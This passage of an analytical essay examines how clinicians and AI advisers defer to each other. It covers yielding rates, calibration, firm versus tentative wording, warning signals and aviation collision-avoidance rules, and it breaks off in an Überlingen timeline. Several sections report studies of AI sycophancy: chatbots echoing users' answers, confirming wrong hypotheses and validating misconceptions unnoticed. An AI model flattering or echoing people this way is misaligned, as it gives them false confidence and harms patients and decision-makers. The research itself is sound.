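| What the AI does when they disagree | Team accuracy |
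|---|---|
| Never yields | 84.7% |
| Yields half the time, whoever is right | 79.8% |
| Always yields | 75.0% |
| Yields half the time if the person is right, a tenth of the time if the person is wrong | 85.3% |

If the partner who is right always prevailed, the team would score 96.3%. The AI alone scores 85%, slightly more than the team does even when its AI never yields.

### When yielding helps

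If the AI always yields, the team is as accurate as the person alone. If it yields in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who is right, the team's accuracy falls between that level and the accuracy the person reaches with firm advice. Yielding this way can therefore help only if the person is more accurate alone than with firm advice, which in the model means that p(1 − RSR) is greater than qRAIR.

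The first quantity is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and its yielding keeps the person from giving up a right answer. The second is the share in which the person would have accepted a correction that the AI withholds by yielding. In the example they are 4.0% and 13.7%, so yielding loses more than three times as many right answers as it saves.

Data from clinicians suggest that this is the usual situation. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* analyses seven studies in which clinicians answered before and after seeing an AI's advice. In all seven, clinicians swapped a wrong answer for the AI's right one more often than the reverse. The counts were closest in a study of ulcerative colitis, at 174 to 141. The formula implies that all seven teams would have done worse if the AI had yielded at random.

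An AI that yields mainly to people who are right can improve on one that never yields, but it has to be quite selective. With the rates above, it must be at least 3.4 times as likely to yield when the person is right as when the person is wrong. In the arguments that Lopez and colleagues staged, GPT-5 was 1.9 times as likely without reasoning and between 3.6 and 4.9 times as likely with it. By this rough standard, only the reasoning versions would help the team, and they would add a fraction of a percentage point. (Those cases were much harder than the CORA questions, so the comparison is loose.)

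A more persuasive AI wouldn't necessarily help either. When CORA's citations seemed to support its answer, the physicians' RAIR was 0.769 and their RSR 0.348. If people always behaved that way, the team would score 84.0% with an AI that never yielded, slightly less than before. The team would gain 2.7 percentage points because people accepted more of the AI's right answers, and lose 3.4 because they gave up more of their own right answers.

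### False confirmation

The formula counts final answers, but an AI's agreement also affects how sure the person feels. Suppose the same doctor and AI answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient's aorta is torn, in 800 cases. The doctor is right in 600 and wrong in 200.

| What the AI does when they disagree | Agrees with a right doctor | Agrees with a wrong doctor | Chance that the doctor is right if the AI agrees |
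|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 510 of 600 | 30 of 200 | 94% |
| Yields half the time if the doctor is right, a tenth if wrong | 555 of 600 | 47 of 200 | 92% |
| Yields half the time, whoever is right | 555 of 600 | 115 of 200 | 83% |
| Always yields | 600 of 600 | 200 of 200 | 75% |

An independent AI's agreement should raise the doctor's confidence from 75% to 94%. If the AI echoes the doctor in half the cases where it would otherwise disagree, its agreement should raise his confidence to only 83%. If it always echoes him, his confidence should stay at 75%. A doctor who doesn't know about the echoing will still feel 94% sure. If he orders a scan whenever he is less than 90% sure, he will skip scans he should have ordered.

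An AI that echoes the doctor also warns him of fewer mistakes. An independent AI would contradict the doctor in 170 of the 200 cases where he is wrong, but the AI that yields half the time would contradict him in 85.

Content steering can have the same effect without any open disagreement. A doctor who has typed his guess into an AI system may see it at the top of the AI's list, mistake this for a second opinion and stop looking for other causes. If he writes the diagnosis in the patient's notes, the next doctor or AI system to read them may take it as established.

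Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found evidence of the first steps. In their trial of 70 American physicians, one group wrote their own answers and then pasted them, with the case, into a customised version of GPT-4, which was instructed to complete an independent analysis before considering the physician's. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's "independent" list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. In 29 matching cases where the AI had not seen a physician's answers, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses in only 3%.

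At least 96% of the physicians in each group said that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Some of that confidence was justified, because among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. But when the AI agreed with a physician, the physician could not tell whether the agreement came from the AI's own analysis or from the pasted text.

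Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, traced errors from people to an AI and back. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final one. People whose first ranking included more items that experts had not chosen also got advice that included more such items. The more of a person's mistakes the AI repeated, the worse that person's final ranking tended to be.

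These are correlations, and copying may not explain all of them. Some wrong items may look useful to both people and AI, and the researchers didn't report what GPT-4o would have advised without seeing anyone's ranking. They trained half of the participants to prompt the AI in ways that discourage agreement. After the training, the AI was less likely to put a person's wrong items in the same positions as the person had, but it didn't repeat fewer of them overall.

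An AI can also create false confidence by choosing which true facts to present. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this mathematically. Suppose a person forms a hypothesis and the AI supplies examples that fit it. If the person takes the examples for a fair sample of the world, they will grow steadily more confident in the hypothesis without getting closer to the truth, even if they reason perfectly.

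They tested this by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, a chatbot offered another sequence that obeyed the rule. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12, which obeys the rule but doesn't test the guess.

| Source of the sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
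|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chatbot told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chatbot told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 with no instruction to confirm people's guesses had much the same effect as the chatbot that was told to confirm them. The puzzle is abstract and nothing depended on the answer, but a doctor could face the same problem. An AI asked about a possible heart attack might list only the true findings that fit that diagnosis, such as chest pain, and leave out one that doesn't, such as a difference in blood pressure between the arms.

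People don't reliably notice when an AI is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with one chatbot that validated their misconceptions and another that corrected them. They relied on unhelpful responses in 47.4% of interactions with the first and 3% with the second, but rated the two equally helpful and reliable. Most participants (71%) didn't notice the sycophancy.

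### Why teams rarely beat their better member

Researchers call a team complementary, or synergistic, when it does better than either partner would alone. With an AI that never yields, the team beats the AI only if the person corrects more of its mistakes than they introduce, so pRSR must be greater than q(1 − RAIR). The example team narrowly fails, because the person corrects a mistake in 7.3% of cases and introduces one in 7.6%.

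Real teams usually fail to match their better partner too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), the meta-analysis behind Emanuel's argument against a physician's veto, found that teams on average beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. Teams beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that partner was the person, but fell 0.54 short when it was the AI.

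One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. An AI judged 73% of hotel reviews correctly and people judged 55% correctly, while together they reached 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time and people were right 81% of the time, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

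A simpler explanation, based on the model, is that people mostly keep their own answers. Suppose they keep 85% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, but accept only 35% of its right answers when they are wrong. If the person is right 85% of the time and the AI 75%, the team scores about 86%, which is better than either alone. If the accuracies are swapped, the team scores about 81%, which is worse than the AI alone. The person is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both cases, but keeping their own answer does less harm when they are more often right.

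The seven clinical studies fit this explanation. In three of them the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and these were the only three in which the team beat both partners. In the other four, the published counts show that clinicians lost more by ignoring the AI when it was right than by following it when it was wrong. They kept at least 84% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but accepted its right answer in at most 41% of the cases where they were wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* attributes these four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the counts point to the opposite problem.

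Teams with newer AI have the same difficulty. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of the better partner in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone. This shortfall is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the two estimates are too uncertain to establish that it grew. The earlier analysis covered mostly traditional AI, which doesn't change its advice to suit the user, so yielding by generative AI could explain an increase, but neither analysis separates the AI's deference from the person's.

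### Why it is hard to pick the right partner

Even when both partners are calibrated, they may be unable to tell who is right when they disagree. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Suppose the doctor in the model always reports 75% confidence and the AI always reports 85%. Both are perfectly calibrated because these figures match their accuracy. But the figures are the same in every case, so they can't be used to identify which disagreements the doctor should win, and the team can do no better than the AI's 85%.

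To do better, the team needs confidence that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were each correct 66% of the time. People were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own first answers when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

A separate program could decide which partner to trust in each case, but *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the program would have to know in which cases each partner is better. It can't know this when the person relies on information it can't observe. For example, a program given only test results can't tell whether a doctor is overruling the AI because of how sick the patient looks or out of habit.

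### Where the model is too simple

The example assumes independent errors, but people and AI systems often get the same cases wrong. Suppose both are wrong in 10% of cases instead of 3.75%, while each keeps the same overall accuracy. Perfect selection would then give 90% accuracy instead of 96.3%, and a team whose AI never yields would score 82.9%. Agreement between them would justify 87.5% confidence instead of 94%.

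Shared errors were common in one of the seven clinical studies, in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from video clips. The published counts imply that the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong in 13% of decisions, compared with about 6% if their errors had been independent. When the two agreed, they were right 83% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors had been independent. In a study of spinal X-rays, shared errors were about as common as they would be if the errors were independent. That team improved most, scoring 88% together when the clinicians scored 79% alone and the AI 78%.

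Shared errors and echoing look the same to the doctor, since in both cases a wrong AI agrees with him, but they have different remedies. If the AI echoed his answer, asking it again without mentioning his view could expose the mistake. If it made the same mistake independently, asking again won't help, and he needs another source of evidence.

The formula also assumes that the team keeps any answer both partners agree on. The endoscopists sometimes changed an answer that the AI had agreed with, which corrected 245 mistakes and turned 173 right answers into wrong ones. Their accuracy was therefore 80.2%, slightly higher than the 79.6% the formula predicts.

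With more than two options, an independent AI's agreement is stronger evidence, because two mistaken partners may choose different wrong answers. If each question has four options and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, agreement justifies 98% confidence. If the AI echoes the person in half the cases where it would otherwise disagree, the figure falls to 84%. This gap is wider than for a yes-or-no question, and diagnosis usually involves many options.

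The model also treats the person's habits as fixed, but people may respond to how often an AI has agreed with them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who ignores the AI when confident and consults it when unsure. The more often the AI contradicts this person's confident answers, the less often they follow it when unsure. For example, if it contradicts 30% of their confident answers, they accept its advice only 70% of the time when unsure.

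In that model, an AI loses nothing by agreeing with confident people, because they would have ignored its objections, and it keeps their trust for cases where they will listen. This is the best argument for letting an AI yield sometimes, but it leaves out false confirmation. A confident doctor who keeps their diagnosis despite the AI's objection might still order another test because of it, and would have less reason to do so if the AI agreed.

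Some evidence suggests that people dislike being contradicted. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user argued for wrong answers, the ordinary chatbot was 59.6% accurate and the firmer one was 81.9% accurate. But people who used the firmer chatbot rated it less trustworthy, respectful and satisfying. They were also more likely to become less confident in their opinions. The study didn't follow anyone long enough to show whether they stopped listening to the chatbot.

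People could also adapt in a useful way. If an AI yields selectively, as in the last row of the first table, it is right in 77% of the disagreements that remain, compared with 65% if it never yields. A person who learned this could accept its advice more often when it persisted, and the team would then score more than 85.3%.

### Experiments that measured both directions

Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of deference separately. Naveed and Fain used simulated users to measure how much the chatbots yielded, and measured the chatbots' effects on people in separate conversations. Everett and colleagues found in one trial that physicians and an AI influenced each other, but didn't report whether physicians' scores fell in the same cases in which the AI copied them. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, studied how 266 people and a language model changed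 each other's opinions, but a change of opinion doesn't necessarily mean that anyone gave up a correct answer.

The closest test is an experiment in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025). Thirty medical students answered 50 multiple-choice questions on children's medicine, discussed some of them with GPT-4 Turbo and answered again. The researchers also recorded the model's answers before and after each discussion, and estimated its confidence by asking it each question ten times and counting how often it repeated its answer.

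On the questions they discussed, the weaker member of each pair improved from 52.6% to 81.5% and the stronger from 76.8% to 82.7%. The model was the stronger member in 26 of the 30 pairs, so it usually gained from talking to a weaker partner.

It could do so because its confidence was informative. When the stronger partner had low confidence, it was right 24.5% of the time and the weaker one 67.0%. In disagreements, the stronger partner adopted the other's answer 47.7% of the time when its confidence was low and 8.9% when it was high. In one conversation, a student supplied a rule about prescribing for children and the model corrected its answer. In another, a student had the right answer, but the model was wrong and fully confident. The student switched to the wrong answer and became more confident in it.

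The students chose which questions to discuss and tended to choose those they felt unsure about, so they were probably more willing to change their minds than people usually are. No comparison group answered these questions again without the AI. The main analysis groups changes of mind by confidence rather than by who was right, so it doesn't give the rates used in the formula. A researcher could calculate them from the same kind of records by counting how often each partner gave up a right answer and how often a wrong one.

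## Matching the AI's firmness to the case and the clinician

In the experiment on children's medicine, one student gave up a right answer because the model gave a wrong one with full confidence. The student might have kept the right answer if the model had been more tentative, but a model that always sounded doubtful would have corrected fewer of the students' mistakes. Ideally, an AI would speak firmly when it is probably right and tentatively when it is probably wrong.

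Researchers use the word "calibration" for two different adjustments to how an AI speaks. One matches its tone to the listener, for example by making it firmer with a junior doctor than with a senior one. The other matches its firmness to its chance of being right. An AI that makes only the first adjustment will be as firm with a junior doctor when it is wrong as when it is right.

### Why tone alone isn't enough

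Suppose a junior doctor and an AI disagree in 250 cases. The AI is right in 200 of them and the doctor is right in the other 50. The doctor can't tell good advice from bad, but accepts 60% of tentative advice and 80% of firm advice. The AI is highly confident in 180 of the 200 cases where it is right and in 15 of the 50 where it is wrong.

| The AI's tone | Doctor's mistakes corrected | Doctor's right answers lost | Net gain |
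|---|---|---|---|
| Always tentative | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Always firm | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| Firm only when highly confident | 156 | 33 | 123 |

If the AI always speaks firmly, the doctor's overall accuracy improves, but he also gives up ten more right answers. With a worse AI that was right in only 50 disagreements while the doctor was right in 100, he would lose a net 30 right answers if the advice were tentative and 40 if it were firm.

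When the AI matches its firmness to its confidence, the doctor gives up seven fewer right answers than when the AI is always equally firm, but also corrects four fewer mistakes. The net gain is small here because the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the doctor. The gain would matter more if the lost answers concerned dangerous conditions, so assertiveness calibration also accounts for the stakes.

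### An agent that spoke differently to juniors and seniors

In a study presented at CHI 2023, Francisco Calisto and colleagues tested the first kind of adjustment in breast imaging. Fifty-two clinicians compared a conventional AI agent with one that was assertive with junior clinicians and offered suggestions to senior ones. According to *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis*, a summary on Calisto's blog, diagnoses were faster and more accurate with the adapted agent, especially among novices. Clinicians also considered it more trustworthy and reliable.

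The adapted agent changed its explanations as well as its tone, so the improvement may have come partly from better content. *Personalized explanations for clinician-AI interaction in breast imaging diagnosis* (Calisto, Abrantes and colleagues, 2025) also treats explanations as part of adapting to a clinician's expertise. An explanation at the right level may help a novice diagnose better, however firmly the agent speaks.

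The summary also doesn't separate cases where the agent was right from cases where it was wrong. Overall accuracy would rise even if novices followed more bad advice, as long as they followed enough additional good advice, as in the second row of the table above.

Phrasing a correction as a suggestion may respect a senior clinician's expertise, but it may also make the correction easier to dismiss. In the study of ear images, professors were right in only 42% of the cases where they rejected the AI's diagnosis.

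Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found only two that examined how the AI communicated. In one, clinicians agreed with the AI more when it told them what to do than when it presented information neutrally. In the other, assertive advice improved some of the clinicians' attitudes to the AI.

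### How people respond to expressions of doubt

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on whether people accept an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer when different phrases introduced it:

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
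| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

An AI could use a short expression of doubt to discourage people from accepting a weak answer, but nearly all of them would then ignore the answer, even when it was right. If a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is low, starting those answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" will make people discard more right answers than wrong ones. Whether this leads to worse decisions depends on how often people would be right in those cases without the model's answer.

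The figures also show that probabilities are hard to express in words. "Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean much the same, yet they were 32 percentage points apart. Some of that gap may be chance, because every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. A designer would still need to test the exact phrases on the intended readers.

Few experiments have matched an AI's firmness to the case and the clinician. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found three papers that varied how an AI expressed confidence, and all three used simulated systems. One compared first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but…", with answers that began "The answer is…".

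Firm wording does the most harm when the AI is wrong. In some conditions of an experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people were more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and less likely to when its confidence was appropriate. This is the best reason to match the AI's firmness to its chance of being right. An AI that judges its own limits poorly could therefore do more harm by expressing confidence than by expressing none.

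An AI's certainty can also affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. This difference is small, and people remained fairly sure of their decisions even when the AI was uncertain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

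### Showing a percentage

A display could give a percentage to avoid the ambiguity of words. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians saw how certain the AI was. In one, the display improved diagnostic performance overall, but performance fell when the AI conveyed high certainty, possibly because clinicians stopped checking. In the other, when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts. A junior doctor may understand that the AI is unsure but not know how to find the right answer.

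An accurate confidence percentage isn't necessarily the most useful one to show. Nalisnick and colleagues describe two earlier studies. In one, people tended to perform better when the displayed confidence was skewed away from the AI's true chance of being right. In the other, confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. Exaggeration may help because people react too weakly to moderate figures, so a more extreme figure brings their response closer to the right one. But a hospital could hardly rely on this, because clinicians who discovered the exaggeration might stop believing the display.

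Even a calibrated percentage can mislead a doctor who knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI reports 80% confidence in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. In 20 of the cases, the doctor strongly suspects another diagnosis after examining the patient, and the AI is right in only 6 (30%). In the other 80, it is right in 74 (93%). The 80% figure is correct on average, but it is far too high when the doctor strongly suspects another diagnosis and too low in the other cases.

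Nalisnick and colleagues describe a proposal by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez to calibrate the AI's confidence separately for different levels of the person's own confidence. In this example, the AI would report 30% when the doctor strongly objected and 93% otherwise. The system needs a measure of the doctor's confidence before it shows a figure, and enough past cases from similar doctors to estimate how well that confidence predicts whether they are right.

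Another tempting rule is to follow whichever partner is more confident. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer 200 yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half hard:

| | 100 easy cases | 100 hard cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, always 75% confident | 100 right | 50 right | 75% |
| AI, 90% confident on easy cases and 60% on hard ones | 90 right | 60 right | 75% |
| Team that follows the more confident partner | 90 right | 50 right | 70% |

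Both partners are calibrated, but the team does worse than either because it follows the AI on the easy cases, where the doctor never errs, and the doctor on the hard ones, where he is only guessing. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that applies to teams of two or more predictors. If a team has only its members' calibrated confidences, no fixed rule for combining them, apart from trivial ones, can guarantee that the team never does worse than its weakest member. A team can still do well with such a rule, but only if it has evidence that the rule suits its cases.

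### When the AI's confidence says little

All of these methods depend on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, as it tended to be in the multiple-choice experiment on children's medicine. But *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which tested a model with patients at a primary care clinic, found that neither the model's confidence nor a second measure of its uncertainty was associated with better diagnostic accuracy. The model's confidence still rose as the conversations went on.

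The model's diagnoses improved with further turns in successful conversations but not in unsuccessful ones. Because its confidence wasn't linked to its accuracy, making it speak more firmly as its confidence rose wouldn't have helped people tell when it was right. The result suggests that a confidence measure tested on exam questions may not work with patients, though the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and real conversations are harder to score than multiple-choice questions.

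Developers can also use confidence to decide whether to show a model's recommendation at all. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about medical images, proposes doing so only when the model's stated confidence passes a threshold, for example 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. Clinicians would receive fewer but more reliable second opinions.

A doctor might then misread a blank display, as pilots can misread a silent alarm, and assume that the AI found nothing wrong when it was actually unsure. A message that the AI had looked at the image but couldn't give a reliable answer would prevent this misunderstanding.

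### A warning signal from three other models

A hospital can ask other models to assess an AI's advice instead of asking the AI how confident it is. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026 with 72 physicians. Three of the six AI recommendations were wrong. To help them judge the recommendations, some of the physicians saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three other models. These two cues produced a gain of 7.6 percentage points.

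This is about half the 14-point loss that flawed recommendations caused in the group's first trial, but the comparison is rough because different physicians took part. The result is also more direct evidence than a rise in trust would be.

Physicians can use the benchmark figure to judge how far to trust the AI in general, but only the traffic light can show which recommendations are wrong, because the benchmark figure is the same for every case. The physicians saw both cues together, so the 7.6 points can't be attributed to either one alone.

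Other experiments suggest that telling people an AI's overall accuracy does little by itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They scored 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers. If the AI had performed as well as before, they could have come much closer to 76% by copying it. Adding explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. Judging by its statistics, the study had only about 27 participants.

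An averaged rating works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models wrongly approves 20% of bad recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve fewer than 1 in 100. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will approve 20 in 100, and the second and third models add nothing. Models could share mistakes because they learned from the same outdated guideline or because the patient's record leaves out a crucial fact.

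In those cases the physician sees a green light on a wrong recommendation. That may be worse than no light, because agreement among several models looks like independent confirmation. The physician might also check other green recommendations less carefully after seeing the signal flag obvious errors.

Averaging also obscures a danger that only one model detects. If two models rate a recommendation 95 out of 100 and the third rates it 20, the average is 70, which looks like mild doubt. But the low rating may reflect an allergy that the other two models missed. Displaying the lowest rating, or the reason for it, would make such a danger harder to overlook but would also cause more false alarms.

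In the first trial, Qazi and colleagues planted the errors themselves. Other models should catch planted errors more easily than errors that models tend to make on their own, because they are less likely to make the planted ones themselves. A signal that worked on planted errors would therefore still need to be tested on real ones.

### Making warnings fit the stakes

A doctor may need a firm warning even when the AI isn't sure, if the possible harm is severe. If an AI puts the chance of a torn aorta at 20%, the patient probably doesn't have one, but the AI should still object strongly to blood thinners until the doctor has ruled it out. It can insist on a scan while making clear that the diagnosis is uncertain.

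*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tested, in real visits, warnings graded by severity. The system, AI Consult, marked possible problems red, yellow or green, and its colours corresponded to how serious clinicians later judged the errors to be. Over time, clinicians with the system had fewer visits that started with a red warning, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes before it alerted them.

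Some clinicians seemed to ignore the warnings. Those who left the most visits in red did worse again towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspect they were generally disengaged. It is also hard to check whether a warning has the right colour, because the two physicians who rated the same visits agreed only weakly on which ones contained errors. The study still usefully complements the trials with written cases, in which physicians don't have patients waiting.

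### Information without a recommendation

The least assertive AI presents the facts and leaves the decision to the clinician. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a firmer one in emergency care for injured children. Under time pressure, 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers read 12 simulated cases and decided whether each child needed a life-saving intervention, either a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They worked without AI, with a display that organised the patient's information, or with that display and a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and made some recommendations wrong.

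Providers were more likely to decide correctly with the information and recommendation than with no AI, while information alone didn't produce a significant improvement. This doesn't show that the recommendation made the difference, because results with the two displays didn't differ significantly. With only 35 participants, the recommendation might have added a lot or almost nothing.

The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already reached an initial decision and could use it to check their answer. A recommendation at the start might have had a different effect, so the result doesn't show that firm advice is safe at every point in an emergency. Neither display slowed decisions, which is important for any remedy in trauma care.

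As a group, providers preferred the version with recommendations, but some thought the advice lacked nuance and could bias them. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite a study in which some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred a summary of information to a risk score that might challenge their authority. A hospital that chose the display its doctors liked best could end up with either version, depending on which doctors it asked.

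### Adjusting the person's confidence instead

People's confidence in their own answers also affects whether they accept advice. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, suggest changing that confidence rather than the AI's tone. They asked 121 online workers to read short summaries of earnings calls and predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall. The workers then saw an AI's prediction and made a final decision. The researchers randomly described the AI as 51% or 80% accurate.

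When a worker and the AI disagreed, the worker switched to the AI's prediction at these rates:

| Worker's confidence in the first answer | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% |

Unsure workers adopted the AI's prediction about 40% of the time even when its stated accuracy was barely better than chance. This may not have reduced their own accuracy much, since they may also have been close to guessing. The stated accuracy clearly affected how often workers adopted the prediction only when they were confident.

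The paper reports that shaping people's confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%, but that figure makes the gain sound much larger than it is. The researchers compared decisions that people made with high and low confidence, then calculated what would happen if someone could control confidence perfectly. They didn't test the effect of changing anyone's confidence. Their figures are also relative changes in how often people accept right or wrong advice. For example, the overall switching rate was 42.3% at low confidence and 23.2% at high confidence, a relative difference of 45%. The share of correct decisions would change by much less.

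The calculation by Takayanagi and colleagues raises people's confidence in their own judgment when the AI is wrong and lowers it when the AI is right. A system that knew when the AI was wrong could simply correct the advice. Without that knowledge, making people more confident would protect them from bad advice but also make them reject good advice. Takayanagi and colleagues can predict whether a person will feel confident with about 67% accuracy, but not whether that confidence is justified.

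The proposed method would be hard to defend in a hospital. The researchers wrote positive, neutral and negative summaries of each company from the same facts, and found that the tone was associated with readers' confidence. The medical equivalent would be to reword a patient's notes to make the doctor feel more or less sure. A doctor who found out would have good reason to distrust the notes. Showing doctors how often they had been right on similar cases would be a more honest way to adjust their confidence, though it would also need testing.

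### Trust, satisfaction and better decisions

Researchers often measure whether people trust an AI without also measuring whether it helps them. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice, but only five measured all three. Just two took place in real clinical settings. In another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but three of those 11 also found over-reliance or a related bias in some cases.

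Clinicians' confidence can rise without much change in their decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI's output but changed their classification in 9.7%. Confidence rose much more often than it fell. No group read the images a second time without AI, so rereading alone may have caused some of the increase.

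*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured team results in a quiz where both people and AI players could buzz in. Teams could mute an AI player before a question. The AI players were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and the people on 20.0%. Teams muted the AI an average of 3.4 questions too early because its early mistakes put them off. They left a bad AI unmuted more often than they muted a good one, but they lost more points by muting a good one. An AI that is too assertive can therefore lose the chance to help later, even on subjects where it is accurate.

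These studies give some reason to think that case-by-case warnings can improve decisions, and the trial by Qazi and colleagues is the most direct evidence. The argument for adapting tone to experience is weaker, because a firm tone can raise both accuracy and the number of errors that juniors accept. No experiment described here varies only the AI's firmness and separately measures how many right answers clinicians gain and lose.

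In such an experiment, clinicians with different levels of experience would record their own answers to the same cases and then receive the same advice. One group would receive it in a tentative tone and another in a firm tone. A third would receive firm advice only if they were juniors, and a fourth only when the AI was likely to be right. The wrong advice would come from real models and include mistakes that several models share. Since assertiveness includes persistence, the clinicians could also argue with the AI, which would restate its concern or give way according to its group's rule. The researchers would report RAIR and RSR for each level of experience, along with the harm the remaining errors could cause.

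To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in RSR from 65% to 75%, a trial would need about 325 decisions that count towards RSR in each group. In the CORA study, only 48 of 736 decisions counted. At that rate, each group would need about 5,000 decisions, or more than 300 physicians answering 16 questions each. Researchers could use fewer physicians if they included more cases in which the AI is wrong, but the physicians might then notice that the AI was unreliable and ignore its advice, however it was worded.

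## Rules for who speaks first and who prevails

A team can also change its procedure without changing the AI's wording. It can set rules in advance for whether the person or the AI answers first, whose instruction prevails when they conflict, and who else hears about a disagreement they can't resolve.

### A machine that outranks the controller

Airliners carry a machine whose commands take priority over a human controller's. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be dangerously close. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, it has two levels of warning:

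| Level | Time before closest approach, at high altitude | What the crew hears | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisory | 48 seconds | "Traffic, traffic" | Look for the other aircraft and prepare, but don't manoeuvre |
| Resolution advisory | 35 seconds | "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend" | Start the manoeuvre within five seconds |

A resolution advisory is a command, despite its name. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

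TCAS gives no such commands close to the ground. In 2025 an airliner and a helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington. The airliner's crew had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier, but the aircraft was too low for a resolution advisory. According to the NTSB (2026), TCAS had worked as designed.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both, along with a late arrival at another airport, while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the planes collided. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't get through to Zurich by phone.

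| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend, and its captain orders a descent |
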